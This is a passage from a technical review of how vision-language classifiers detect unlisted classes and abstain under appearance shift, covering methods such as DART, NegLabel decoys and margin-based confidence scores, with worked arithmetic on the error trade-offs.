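An operator therefore still needs a classifier that stays accurate when appearance changes, or a selector that catches its mistakes. *ΔEnergy* (2025) notes that full-spectrum benchmarks don't focus on improving a vision-language model's accuracy under covariate shift, and aims to improve both accuracy and detection. One can improve while the other gets worse. When Noda and colleagues used a method called CoOp to adapt CLIP to camera-trap pictures, with 16 labelled images per class, accuracy on the listed animals rose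 from 8–15% to about 41%, but AUROC for detecting unlisted animals fell from 76% to 71%.

### When every input is shifted

A change in the weather alters the unlisted animals as well as the listed ones. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, found that the two groups remain separable when this happens, but that the direction separating them in the network's features moves. Their method, DART, follows that direction as unlabelled batches of images arrive:

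1. In the first batch, sort the images by MSP and split them into two groups at the cut-off that best separates the scores. Average the features of each group to get a "listed" and an "unlisted" prototype.
2. For each image in the next batch, measure its distance d_L to the listed prototype and d_U to the unlisted one. The score is d_U / (d_L + d_U), so an image at distances of 3 and 6 scores 0.67.
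3. Split the batch by this score, drop images unusually far from their prototype, and move each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.
4. Do this at several layers of the network and average the scores, because blur and noise damage different layers.
5. Every tenth batch, check against MSP whether the two prototypes have changed places, and swap them if so.

Lee and colleagues used ImageNet as the listed data and five other datasets (ImageNet-O, Places, SUN, iNaturalist and Textures) as the unlisted data. They applied 15 types of corruption, at the highest severity, to both. With CLIP, DART's average AUROC was 96.30%, 12.12 points higher than the best of four other CLIP-based methods. On clean images the gain was only 2.5 points. Methods that compare an image with training statistics did very badly under corruption. For example, ViM's AUROC with a conventional network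 fell from 88% to 30%, far worse than chance.

These results depend on favorable conditions. Half of every batch was unlisted, which gives DART many images for its second prototype. In a separate test on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, AUROC fell from 96% to 70% when listed images made up 90% of each batch. Lee and colleagues restored AUROC to 96% by starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly, but an operator would need to know the mix to assemble such batches. Combining all five outside datasets also cut AUROC to 68%.

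The most informative failure came when the listed images were severely damaged and the unlisted ones only mildly. AUROC dropped below 0.4%, which means the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues suspect that the damaged images' low MSP values kept the correction in step 5 from working. They consider such uneven damage unlikely when all the images come from the same scene. It could still happen if, for example, the listed animals came out mainly at night.

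*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) deals with slower changes, over years or recording sessions. It keeps CLIP fixed and gives it images with captions. It combines four scores, which compare the image and its caption with the listed class names and with each listed class's typical pattern of class probabilities in the current period. It learns only two weights, and training penalises any difference between the combined scores of clean and corrupted copies of each image. The threshold stays where it was in the first period.

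CLEAR100 contains images in 100 classes spread over ten periods. In a test on this set, with everyday scenes from COCO as the unlisted images, T-QPM accepted 17% of the unlisted images early on and 21% later, at the threshold that accepted 95% of the listed ones. The best competing method accepted 25% early on and 31% later. In a separate test, removing the penalty for differences between clean and corrupted copies raised the share of unlisted images accepted from 10% to 20%. That test used an extra loss term missing from the paper's main description, which probably explains its lower starting figure.

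T-QPM needs labelled images from every period and a caption for every picture, and a wildlife camera provides neither. T-QPM is also more likely to reject an image the better its caption matches the listed classes. Naiknaware and Sekeh explain this as a way to catch images whose captions resemble the listed classes but whose contents don't. But T-QPM applies the same penalty to an ordinary picture of a dog captioned "a dog" when dogs are a listed class, so some of the gain may come from differences between the sources of the captions. Naiknaware and Sekeh call caption quality a largely unexplored factor.

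### Telling the causes apart

DART and T-QPM still give each input a single score, and *Beyond Binary* argues that no single score can identify the cause. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, several detectors separated altered images and unseen classes from familiar images, but gave the different kinds of outlier heavily overlapping scores. The paper also proves that if a score gives some different inputs the same value, there are two different shifts that produce identical distributions of scores.

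The paper's alternative, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It compares an image with its reconstructions at several noise levels, using several measures of similarity, and keeps all the scores as a list. With a model trained on butterflies, for example, structural similarity detected flipped or partly blacked-out pictures, while a perceptual measure was more sensitive to pictures of other objects. DISC could then classify the type of outlier as well as detect it.

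The proof's construction also works for any list of measurements that discards some information about the image, so the proof is a weaker argument against single scores than it seems. Adding measurements makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. The paper also treats each corruption and each outside dataset as its own type, and telling butterflies from flipped photographs is easier than telling unseen classes from changed appearance in general.

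An operator can choose a repair without automatically identifying the type of shift in each input. Rejected pictures often go to a person anyway, who can usually see whether one shows a fox or a foggy badger, and a tally of a few dozen would show which problem is more common. The tally also has to include some accepted pictures, because the person who handles rejections never sees pictures from missing classes that pass the threshold.

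## What happens to error as class names are added?

If many of the checked pictures show foxes, adding "fox" to the list of class names should let the model label some of them correctly. But the model may also choose "fox" for pictures of reddish dogs that it used to label correctly.

### Gains and losses from a longer list

A CLIP-style model scores each name independently. The similarity between a picture and "dog" is the same whether or not "fox" is on the list, so adding names changes the model's answer only when a new name outscores every old one. If each picture also has exactly one correct name, only a few outcomes are possible.

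| Picture before the change | What the new names can do |
|---|---|
| Class listed, answer right | make the answer wrong, if a new name scores highest |
| Class listed, answer wrong | nothing useful, because an old wrong name still outscores the right one |
| Class missing, name now added | make the answer right, if the correct name scores highest |
| Class missing, name still missing | nothing useful |

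Let g be the share of all pictures that the longer list puts right, and l the share that it makes wrong. If the system answers everything, then

R_new = R_old − g + l,

and the total error falls only if g exceeds l. In terms of the earlier formula R = u + (1 − u)e, a longer list can lower u, but it can never lower the error rate on the classes that were already listed.

The gain g can't exceed the share of pictures that belong to the newly listed classes, whereas l can be as large as the old accuracy. In the earlier invented example, going from 1,000 to 20,000 names cut u from 5% to 0.5%, so g was at most 4.5 points. The error rose by 21.3 points, so l was between 21.3 and 25.8 points.

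The same arithmetic works for a single name. Suppose the system is right on 76% of pictures, foxes make up 2%, and the model recognises 80% of them once "fox" is listed. Then g is 1.6 points. If the model now answers "fox" on 1 in 100 of the pictures the system used to get right, l is 0.76 points, and the name is worth adding. An okapi that appears once in 10,000 pictures can contribute at most 0.01 points to g. Adding "okapi" raises the total error if the model gives that answer on more than 1 in 7,600 of the pictures the system used to get right. By this count an operator should leave most very rare classes off the list, unless missing one would be unusually harmful.

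The formula stops being exact when class names affect each other's scores. *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation* (Reichard, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2025) labels every pixel of a picture using a model that mixes information across the listed classes before choosing one. Adding a name to such a model's list can change how the old names rank, so it could even correct a mistake on a class that was already listed. The same is true of a chatbot that reads all the options in its prompt.

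Adding class names without changing the threshold also tends to make a classifier abstain more often and give fewer correct answers. If its answer to an input stays the same, a new name can only lower that answer's MSP, because the softmax divides by a larger total. The margin can't rise either, because the second-highest logit can't fall.

### Adding names while the images stay the same

Miller and colleagues tested longer lists of class names on the ImageNet validation images. They added names from WordNet that shared a grandparent in its hierarchy with an ImageNet class but not a direct parent, so that the new names were related to the old ones but not too close. They repeated this with ten random seeds. As the list grew, ordinary accuracy fell, and the scores became worse at separating right answers from missing-name errors. They concluded that running a model with every noun in the language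 may not be a feasible solution to the problem of unlisted classes.

The experiment measures l but can't measure g, because every image belonged to one of the original 1,000 classes. No new name could be correct, so accuracy could only fall or stay level. The decline in detection is partly due to the lower accuracy, because precision falls when there are fewer right answers. A score that carried no information would have a precision of 38% with CLIP's 31,023 right answers and 33% with 25,000.

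Their figures for the original list give a rough idea of g's effect. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, so a model given only 500 of the names can be right on at most half the images. With all 1,000 names, CLIP was right on 62.1%. Adding the second 500 names must therefore cut its total error by at least 12 points, even after counting the images that the new names cause it to get wrong. For LanguageBind, which was right on 78.5%, the cut is at least 28 points.

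*Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five. When the list contained only the five insect names, CLIP labelled 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly. Adding the other 95 names reduced its accuracy on the same pictures to 57.0%. On a stream of only insects, l is therefore 24.2 points and g is zero.

Let u be the share of pictures that show one of the other 95 classes, and suppose CLIP would recognise 60% of those once it had their names. Then g = 0.6u and l = 0.242(1 − u), so the longer list lowers error only if u is above 29%. That is likely for someone sorting holiday photographs, but an entomologist with a light trap should keep the five names because few of the pictures would show any of the other classes.

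The drop in accuracy varies between groups. Averaged over lists of growing length, accuracy fell by half a point on flowers but by 21 points on medium-sized mammals. The drop also depends more on which names are added than on how many. Ren and colleagues searched WordNet for the most damaging additions to the ten names of CIFAR-10, and adding just three, "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae", cut accuracy by 52.7 points.

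The paper attributes this fragility to small margins. On CIFAR-100, the cosine similarity between a picture and its correct name averaged 0.26, compared with 0.20 across all picture-name pairs, correct or not. The median gap between the correct name and the most similar wrong name was 0.005, so a new name has to fit only slightly better than the old ones to change the answer.

Ren and colleagues also added names together with their pictures, and average accuracy fell from 78.0% on lists of five names to 69.6% over the growing lists. They take this as evidence that researchers had overestimated how open CLIP is. It is good evidence that recognition gets harder, but it doesn't show that adding names leaves an operator worse off. A group's pictures entered the test only when its names did, so the accuracy for shorter lists didn't include errors on pictures whose names were missing.

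### Lists of 1,000 and 200 names

Published results for lists of class names of different lengths seem to offer an easier way to measure the effect. The table gives DFN CLIP's error at full coverage on plain ImageNet and on three of Heng and Soh's mixed test sets, calculated as before from the scores they report.

| Test set | Names on the list | Recovered error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 15.7% |
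| ImageNet-R mixture | 200 | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-A mixture | 200 | 10.3% |
| ObjectNet mixture | shortened to match | 24% |

The drop from 15.7% to 5.5% is consistent with the trade, since removing 800 names that apply to none of the pictures cannot add errors. But the pictures and the classes differ too. The ordinary photographs in the ImageNet-R mixture must come from its 200 classes, because photographs of the other 800 would all have counted as errors, and the 200 may be easier to tell apart. ObjectNet's list is also much shorter than ImageNet's, yet its error is higher, presumably because the objects are in odd positions and photographed from unusual angles.

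To isolate the effect of the list, an experimenter would classify the same photographs of those 200 classes with each list. The difference in error would be l for the 800 extra names.

The accuracies printed in Heng and Soh's text (80.39% and 84.33%) are no help with this comparison, since they don't match the tables.

### Names that only trigger abstention

An operator who doesn't need to identify foxes may still want to add "fox" as a decoy. The system compares the picture with that name but never gives it as an answer, and abstains if the name fits the picture too well.

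A decoy can prevent an error without being the correct name. If "coyote" outscores "dog" on a picture of a fox, the system abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. The system still never labels a picture from a missing class correctly, but it mislabels fewer of them. A decoy can also win on a picture that the system would have labelled correctly, in which case the system loses a correct answer but doesn't make a mistake.

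The crudest decoys are meaningless strings. Miller and colleagues generated random ones of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", and treated a picture as unknown if a decoy scored highest. The results for ImageBind without a confidence threshold were as follows.

| Random words | Missing-name errors | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 38,405 | 76.8% |
| 500 | 29,172 | 35,859 | 71.7% |
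| 2,500 | 22,872 | 34,179 | 68.4% |

Adding the first 500 words removed about eight errors for every right answer lost, and adding the next 2,000 removed fewer than four. In total, adding all 2,500 words removed 54% of the errors and 11% of the right answers.

Half the trials in this experiment had no correct name available, which makes the decoy words look more useful than they would be if missing classes were rarer. If 5% of inputs came from missing classes, the decoy words would remove 27 missing-class errors and 80 right answers per 1,000 inputs. Counting only these, the decoys are worth using if an abstention is less than about a quarter as bad as a mistake. They probably also remove some ordinary mistakes, which would make them worth using even if an abstention were somewhat worse than that.

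For CLIP and ALIGN, using 500 random words as decoys mostly removed low-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would also catch. For ImageBind, the decoys also removed some confident errors that a threshold would miss.

Miller and colleagues also tried drawing random text vectors directly instead of using words. The effect depended almost entirely on the model. With 2,500 such vectors, CoCa still made 49,866 of its 50,000 missing-name errors. SigLIP made only 2,258, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%.

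### The NegLabel score

Real words make better decoys, and the best known method for using them is NegLabel. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, keep the decoys out of the contest for the answer altogether. The classifier picks the best listed name as before, and a separate score decides whether the picture belongs to any listed class. Let P be the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the listed names, and N the same sum over the decoys. The score is

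S = P / (P + N).

Jiang and colleagues set τ to 0.01, which multiplies the cosine similarities by 100. Accuracy at full coverage doesn't change, because the decoys never replace an answer.

A decoy makes the system abstain only if it fits the picture. In the earlier fox example, deleting "fox" left "dog" with a logit of 27 and "bus" with 20. If "fox" is a decoy with a logit of 30, S is 0.05 and the system abstains. If the only decoy is "teapot", with a logit of 20, S is 0.999 and the system labels the fox a dog.

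Because P adds up all the listed names, S does not measure confusion among them. If an image of a husky gets logits of 30 for both "husky" and "malamute", and the decoys stay near 20, S is close to 1 even though the two names are equally likely. Jiang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since their aim is to detect unlisted classes. A selective classifier would need another score to catch mistakes between listed classes.

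The method chooses its decoys in three steps:

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as candidates.
2. Measure how far each candidate's text vector lies from the listed names, using the distance at the fifth percentile. With 1,000 listed names, that is roughly the distance to the fiftieth closest, which keeps one odd listed name from ruling out a good candidate.
3. Keep the 10,000 candidates that lie farthest away.

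NegLabel keeps distant words to avoid decoys that fit pictures of listed classes. To limit the effect of any that do, it also splits the decoys into 100 groups, computes S for each group, and averages the results.

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why having many decoys helps. Suppose each decoy matches a listed-class picture with probability p₁ and an unlisted one with a higher probability p₂, independently of the other decoys. With M decoys, the average number of matches is Mp₁ or Mp₂, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of M. If p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.02, 100 decoys give averages of 1 and 2, and the counts overlap too much to separate the two kinds of picture reliably. With 10,000 decoys, the averages are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14. A cut-off at 116 matches would then keep 95% of the listed-class pictures and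 hardly any of the others.

In practice, adding names eventually stops helping. The table gives results for CLIP with ImageNet's 1,000 names, averaged over four collections of outside images. The last column is the share of outside images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ImageNet images.

| Decoys | AUROC | Outside images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.1% |
| 10,000 | 94.2% | 25.4% |
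| 20,000 | 93.9% | 26.6% |
| 50,000 | 92.7% | 31.7% |

The method adds the most distant decoy words first, so later decoys are closer to the listed names and match pictures of the listed classes better. This narrows the gap between p₁ and p₂. Later decoys also overlap in meaning with earlier ones, so the matches are no longer independent.

Results varied widely by type of image, which the averages don't show. With 10,000 decoys, the system accepted only 1.9% of the wildlife images from iNaturalist but 44% of the texture close-ups.

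### Decoys for near misses

NegLabel selects words that are distant from the class names, so it is unlikely to select the names of objects that resemble a known class. If the class list contains "dog", for example, "fox" is a poor candidate, even though the classifier is likely to call a fox a dog.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues built a test of such cases from errors in ImageNet itself. A recent project to relabel the 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without any ImageNet class. Two annotators independently examined each of these, using a description by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label, and the ImageNet classes most easily confused with the picture. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. They kept an image only if they could name a specific class outside ImageNet's 1,000 and saw no object from those 1,000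 classes in it.

That left 655 images from 522 classes. Just over half show something closely related to the class in the original label. For example, ImageNet had a tayra labelled as a weasel and a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. Because the images came through ImageNet's collection process, differences in photographic style give a detector little help. But people had already mistaken these images for listed classes, so they are harder to detect than typical images of unlisted objects.

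Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested eight vision-language models with several sets of decoys. The table shows what share of the 655 images the models accepted, on average, when the threshold was set to keep 95% of the ordinary ImageNet images.

| Decoys | Number | Unlisted images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven logit-based scores) | 0 | 77.8% |
| Distant WordNet words | 5,000 | 74.6% |
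| Outlier categories suggested by GPT-5.4 for the whole list | 500 | 70.2% |
| Near relatives suggested by GPT-5.4 for each class | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
| Near relatives and WordNet words together | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
| The correct names of the unlisted classes | 522 | 13.8% |

All the rows with decoys use the NegLabel score, but EOE, the method with 500 suggested categories, adds a penalty term to it.

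Distant words barely helped. Near relatives helped much more, because they named things easily confused with a listed class in a photograph. GPT-5.4 proposed 20 of these names for each class. A 45-point gap remained between the best usable decoys and the correct names, which no operator would have in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models can tell these images apart well enough, and that the main difficulty is finding the right words.

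This is mostly convincing, but the gap probably overstates what better coverage alone would achieve. The list of correct names is complete, and it also leaves out the thousands of irrelevant names that a usable list would contain, each of which might fit some picture of a listed class. The problem shows up when GPT-5.4 is asked for more relatives. The share accepted levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 names per class, and rose to 60.9% with all the names from ten rounds of suggestions, about 74 per class.

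The result also doesn't mean that the models could name the unlisted objects. A tayra counts as a success if any decoys make S low enough, whether or not "tayra" scores highest. If the operator offered the 522 names as answers, g would depend on how often the model chose the right one.

Distant WordNet words sometimes worked better as decoys than near relatives. On plant images from iNaturalist, the models accepted 1.2% of the images when the decoys were distant WordNet words and 40% when they were near relatives. Averaged over 13 other collections of outside images, the figures were 47% and 58%, and the two sets together did about as well as the WordNet words alone. Choosing decoys therefore still takes some knowledge of which images will turn up, since foxes need different decoys from teapots. It takes less knowledge than writing a complete list of answers, because a decoy only has to be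 close to what is in the image.

### Synonyms and broader names

The formula for g and l assumes that each picture has only one correct name, but some have several. If the list has "sofa" and the operator adds "couch", the classifier will label some sofa pictures "couch" instead. A test that accepts only the original label counts these pictures as part of l, although the new label is just as useful to someone looking for sofas. Some of the error that Ren and colleagues caused by adding three names is of this kind, because "equidae" is the horse family and CIFAR-10 has a class for horses.

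If the operator treats "sofa" and "couch" as two names for one class, a new name can also correct a mistake on a class already listed, which the formula rules out. Suppose that, for a picture of a sofa, the model gives "sofa" a logit of 26 and "bed" a logit of 27. Adding "couch" at 28 makes the answer correct without covering any new class. If s counts these corrections, the change in error becomes l − g − s. A longer list can therefore reduce error even when u is already zero, provided that the extra names describe the listed classes better.

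A decoy that is a synonym for one of the answers only does harm. If "couch" is a decoy and "sofa" is an answer, the system will tend to abstain on sofas. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore removed every suggested name that matched an ImageNet class or one of its WordNet synonyms.

Broader names are harder to deal with because they change what counts as missing. A list of farm animals has no correct name for an okapi until the operator adds "animal", and adding "object" would bring u close to zero for almost any stream of pictures. But the model may then answer "animal" for a cow, which is true but possibly useless. Whether that answer belongs in l depends on what the operator wanted to know, so neither u nor the error rate has a definite value until someone decides which answers are good enough.

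Reichard and colleagues had to make that decision in order to score a system with no fixed list of class names. The system uses an image tagger to propose names for whatever is in the picture, then segments the picture using those names. The tagger might output "tower" where the label in the test data is "building", or "car" where the label is "vehicle".

They therefore score the results in two ways. Hard scoring accepts a name only if it matches the dataset's label exactly. Soft scoring converts each proposed name to the dataset label with the most similar text vector, and discards it if the similarity is below a threshold. In their main comparison they set that threshold to zero, so every name is converted to a dataset label. This is a reasonable way to accept synonyms, but it also brings back the finite list of labels during scoring. If the tagger correctly reports a bathtub and the dataset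 has no such class, soft scoring converts "bathtub" to the most similar label in the dataset.

People also struggle to decide whether an image's class is missing from the list. Of the 2,597 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues examined, the annotators found a listed class in 962 and an identifiable unlisted one in 655. They couldn't settle the remaining 980, some of which were too degraded to judge. The earlier project had marked 474 of the images as showing no ImageNet class, but 197 of those contained a listed object. An operator who estimates u by checking a few dozen images should expect similar disagreements, particularly when the list contains many closely related names.

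## Does one confidence score work under both shifts?

If people can't always tell whether an image's class is missing from the label set, a single selector score that works under both shifts would help. Heng and Soh provide the most direct evidence, because they tested the same scores on the same classifiers under both shifts.

### The same scores under both shifts

In each test, they mixed ordinary ImageNet images with one set of either altered or outside images. They kept each classifier fixed and changed only the score.

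The table gives average AURCs in hundredths; lower is better. The covariate-shift averages include plain ImageNet. The averages for CLIP, but not EVA, also include the three test sets with shortened label lists. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Score | EVA, covariate | EVA, semantic | CLIP, covariate | CLIP, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.43 | 8.20 | 8.43 | 11.6 |
| Maximum logit | 6.99 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
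| Mahalanobis distance | 5.60 | 6.60 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| KNN | 5.56 | 6.62 | 9.83 | 13.1 |
| Margin | 4.11 | 6.80 | 5.67 | 9.73 |
| Δ-MDS | 4.18 | 5.70 | 6.50 | – |
| Δ-KNN | 4.31 | – | 5.89 | 9.09 |
| Δ-MDS with margin | 3.86 | 5.75 | 5.12 | – |
| Δ-KNN with margin | 4.00 | – | 5.01 | 8.31 |

(For the maximum logit on CLIP, the paper prints a covariate average of 11.3, the same as for Mahalanobis distance. The seven results it lists average 9.4.)

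On EVA, the margin clearly beats plain Mahalanobis distance under covariate shift (4.11 vs. 5.60, lower is better), but distance is slightly better under semantic shift (6.60 vs. 6.80 for the margin). This pattern is plausible because distance measures only how unusual an image is. On CLIP, the margin beats both plain distance scores under both shifts.

The margin's large lead over MSP on CLIP is less convincing because Heng and Soh seem to have left out CLIP's constant factor. Sahoo and colleagues included it, and their rankings by MSP and by margin correlated at 0.97–0.99 on the 60 categories of NICO++. The missing constant would also explain why SIRC, which adjusts MSP using a feature-based score, did worse than chance on ordinary ImageNet images with CLIP. If MSP is close to 1/1,000 for every image, the feature-based score determines almost the whole ranking.

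The Δ scores compare an image's distance to images the model previously classified correctly with its distance to those it misclassified. Combining Δ-KNN with the margin gives the best results on CLIP under both shifts. On EVA under semantic shift, Δ-MDS alone does slightly better than Δ-MDS combined with the margin (5.70 versus 5.75, where lower is better).

The average NAURCs, 0.137 and 0.176, exaggerate that gap. On the iNaturalist mixture, the paper reports NAURCs of 0.087 and 0.130 for nearly identical AURCs of 5.63 and 5.64, so the two NAURCs can't both be right. Recalculating the combination's average from its AURCs gives about 0.139 instead of 0.176, which leaves the two scores practically tied. The combination is ahead under covariate shift, 3.86 to 4.18, so it is the better choice for an operator who doesn't know which shift to expect.

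### Why the averages can't be compared across shifts

Every score in the table has a higher AURC under semantic shift than under covariate shift. AURC also depends on how many outside images the experimenters added, so the higher values don't show that scores rank images less well when classes are missing.

The published results for the iNaturalist test are consistent with a mixture of 50,000 ImageNet images and 10,000 outside images. In that mixture, the outside images cause more than half of CLIP's mistakes. The table, whose last row is invented, shows how the share of outside images changes the lowest AURC any selector could reach.

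| Outside images | CLIP's error at full coverage | AURC of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 1.3 |
| 1 in 26 (ImageNet-O) | 18.9% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 6 (iNaturalist, SUN, Places) | 29.8% | 4.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 57.9% | 21.4 |

When Heng and Soh added the iNaturalist images, the AURC of Δ-KNN with the margin more than doubled, from 3.98 to 8.60, but its NAURC fell from 0.187 to 0.148, so the ranking was closer to perfect. Across all the tests with 1,000 names, this score's average NAURC is practically the same under covariate shift (0.187) and semantic shift (0.182).

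NAURC only partly removes the problem. If a score catches one kind of mistake better than another, its NAURC will still depend on the mixture, and the best score may change with the mixture too. EVA's results are an example.

| Test images | Outside images | Margin | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet alone | none | 2.33 | 4.01 |
| with ImageNet-O | 1 in 26 | 3.82 | 4.58 |
| with iNaturalist | 1 in 6 | 6.92 | 6.64 |
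| with Places | 1 in 6 | 8.21 | 7.78 |
| with SUN | 1 in 6 | 8.25 | 7.41 |

The margin performs better than distance when outside images are rare, but worse when they make up a sixth of the total. The kind of outside image also changes, so their share may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, this pattern is expected if distance is better at catching unseen classes and the margin is better at catching ordinary mistakes. An operator who expects one input in a hundred to come from an unseen class should therefore give more weight to the first two rows than to distance's narrow lead in the average.

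### Mistakes among the most confident answers

In medicine, for example, an operator may want the system to answer only the inputs it is most confident about. The full AURC can hide failures on those inputs, so Liang and colleagues also report the average selective risk up to a coverage of 10% or 50%.

EVA was tested on the 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, first alone and then mixed with 17,256 images of unseen classes from OpenImage-O. The table gives the average risks in percent.

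| Score | Ordinary images, up to 10% coverage | With unseen classes, up to 10% | With unseen classes, up to 50% | With unseen classes, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.16 | 1.04 | 3.34 | 11.7 |
| KNN | 0.99 | 1.18 | 3.23 | 10.8 |
| MSP | 3.20 | 13.1 | 7.52 | 12.6 |
| Maximum logit | 5.53 | 21.1 | 11.9 | 14.9 |

With unseen classes in the mix, MSP's average risk is 13.1% up to a coverage of 10% but 7.5% up to 50%, so a stricter threshold makes the answers less reliable. Averaged over the full range of coverage, MSP looks only slightly worse than the margin. Liang and colleagues found that most scores became less reliable in the same way, with risk rising almost back to the error rate for all images as coverage approached zero. The exceptions were KNN and two versions of the margin, one of which adjusts for the size of each class's weights in the network.

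Even on ordinary images alone, MSP's average risk was higher at coverages up to 10% (3.2%) than at coverages up to 50% (2.4%). Unseen classes made this problem worse.

KNN's good result should be discounted somewhat. Liang and colleagues used two nearest neighbours because that setting worked best, and they found the method very sensitive to the number of neighbours, the task and the classifier. The mixture also suited a distance score, since about three-quarters of EVA's mistakes came from unseen classes.

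Another test included 950,000 additional images, made by applying 19 kinds of artificial corruption to each ordinary image. With both shifts present, the margin had the lowest AURC, at 5.43, against 6.56 for MSP and 7.16 for KNN. Only 1.7% of all the images were from unseen classes, so this is a weaker test of both shifts together than it sounds.

### Other classifiers and other tasks

Heng and Soh suggest that Mahalanobis scores suit EVA because supervised training tends to make each class's features roughly Gaussian, whereas CLIP's training doesn't. Two of their results count against this as a full explanation. KNN also does badly on CLIP, even though it makes no Gaussian assumption, and plain Mahalanobis distance fails on a ResNet-50, which is also a supervised classifier.

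They included the ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, to check that the gains from their scores didn't depend on the large-scale pretraining behind CLIP and EVA. The table gives its results under covariate shift, again in hundredths.

| Score | Average AURC | AURC with sketches |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 16.5 | 23.4 |
| Margin | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.9 | 58.4 |
| KNN | 36.4 | 40.2 |
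| Δ-MDS | 21.1 | 30.3 |
| Δ-KNN | 25.3 | 36.0 |
| Δ-MDS with margin | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| Δ-KNN with margin | 16.0 | 24.3 |

The combinations still have the lowest averages, but they beat the margin by only 0.2 to 0.4, and MSP does better than either combination on sketches. Without the margin, both Δ scores do much worse than MSP. On sketches, plain Mahalanobis distance has an NAURC of 1.19, worse than a random ordering. So distance scores seem to need good features, and EVA's may come more from its pretraining than from its supervised labels. Heng and Soh didn't test the ResNet-50 under semantic shift.

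The margin also loses its advantage on some tasks. Liang and colleagues tested a classifier for camera-trap pictures on a mixture of familiar and new locations. Over the full range of coverage, the margin and MSP were practically tied, with AURCs of 10.0 and 10.1, while the maximum logit was much worse at 27.9. Up to 10% coverage, MSP had a lower average risk (1.4%) than the margin (1.8%).

For Amazon reviews by new users, where the classifier predicts the star rating, MSP did slightly better than the margin in both papers. Heng and Soh got their best result there, 13.6, by combining Δ-MDS with MSP, compared with 13.9 for MSP alone.

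Sharma and Dutta found a similar near-tie on ImageNet-Sketch. They tried rejecting the sketches with the largest sets of plausible names, and separately rejecting those whose top answer had the lowest confidence. At the same coverage, the share of remaining sets that included the right name differed by no more than about one percentage point. The two signals were only moderately correlated, so the two methods must often have rejected different sketches.

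### Who gets an answer

A score can rank images well overall and still make the system abstain far more often on one group. Sahoo and colleagues measure this with the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus coverage for the group the system answers least often. The groups are the combinations of bird and background on Waterbirds and the six settings on NICO++. Every image's true class is in the label set, so these experiments test only covariate shift.

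The table compares the margin with the maximum logit when the target is to answer 80% of the pictures. Worst-group risk is the highest error rate that any group has on its answered pictures.

| Dataset and model | Coverage gap, margin | Coverage gap, maximum logit | Worst-group risk, margin | Worst-group risk, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 | 4.2 | 28.1% | 26.1% |
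| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 | 4.0 | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 | 6.4 | 11.3% | 16.7% |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.8% | 15.4% |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 | 5.3 | 2.6% | 9.1% |

Using the maximum logit makes coverage on Waterbirds more even but does not clearly change worst-group risk. On NICO++, it raises that risk by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

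A narrower gap is not much of an achievement by itself, because an operator could close it completely by abstaining at random. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compare each score with a randomized margin,

s = (1 − λ)F + λU,

where F is the margin's percentile among calibration images and U is a random number between 0 and 1. If a picture's margin is at the 90th percentile and its random number is 0.2, then with λ = 0.5 it scores 0.55. Raising λ shrinks the gap between groups but lets in more mistakes. A score is worth using only if no value of λ does at least as well on both the gap and the overall risk.

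On Waterbirds, the maximum logit did better than the randomized margin, with a risk 2.1 to 3.3 points lower at the same coverage gap. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, it did worse than even the plain margin, which had both a smaller coverage gap and a lower risk. For the other two models on NICO++, it performed about as well as the randomized margin.

The maximum logit equals the average of the two largest logits plus half the margin between them. Whether the maximum logit treats groups more evenly than the margin depends on which of the two parts, the average or the margin, contains more information about the group. On Waterbirds, the margin contains more, because a background that matches the bird widens it. On NICO++, the pattern is weakly reversed.

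Sahoo and colleagues also prove how a group's place in the ranking determines how often it gets an answer. Let π be the group's share of the pictures and A the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the group's coverage falls short of the overall figure by

(1 − π)(½ − A).

If a group makes up 10% of the pictures and A is 0.4, the group's coverage is on average 9 points too low. An operator can estimate A without knowing which answers are right, but must know which group each picture belongs to.

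These gaps changed even between models of the same family. With a larger version of OpenAI's CLIP, accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.5% to 95.0%, but the margin's coverage gap grew from 13 to 32 points. With a larger LAION model, the gap shrank from 22 to 9 points. The margin still had lower overall error in all six comparisons in the table.

### Rankings of detectors across datasets

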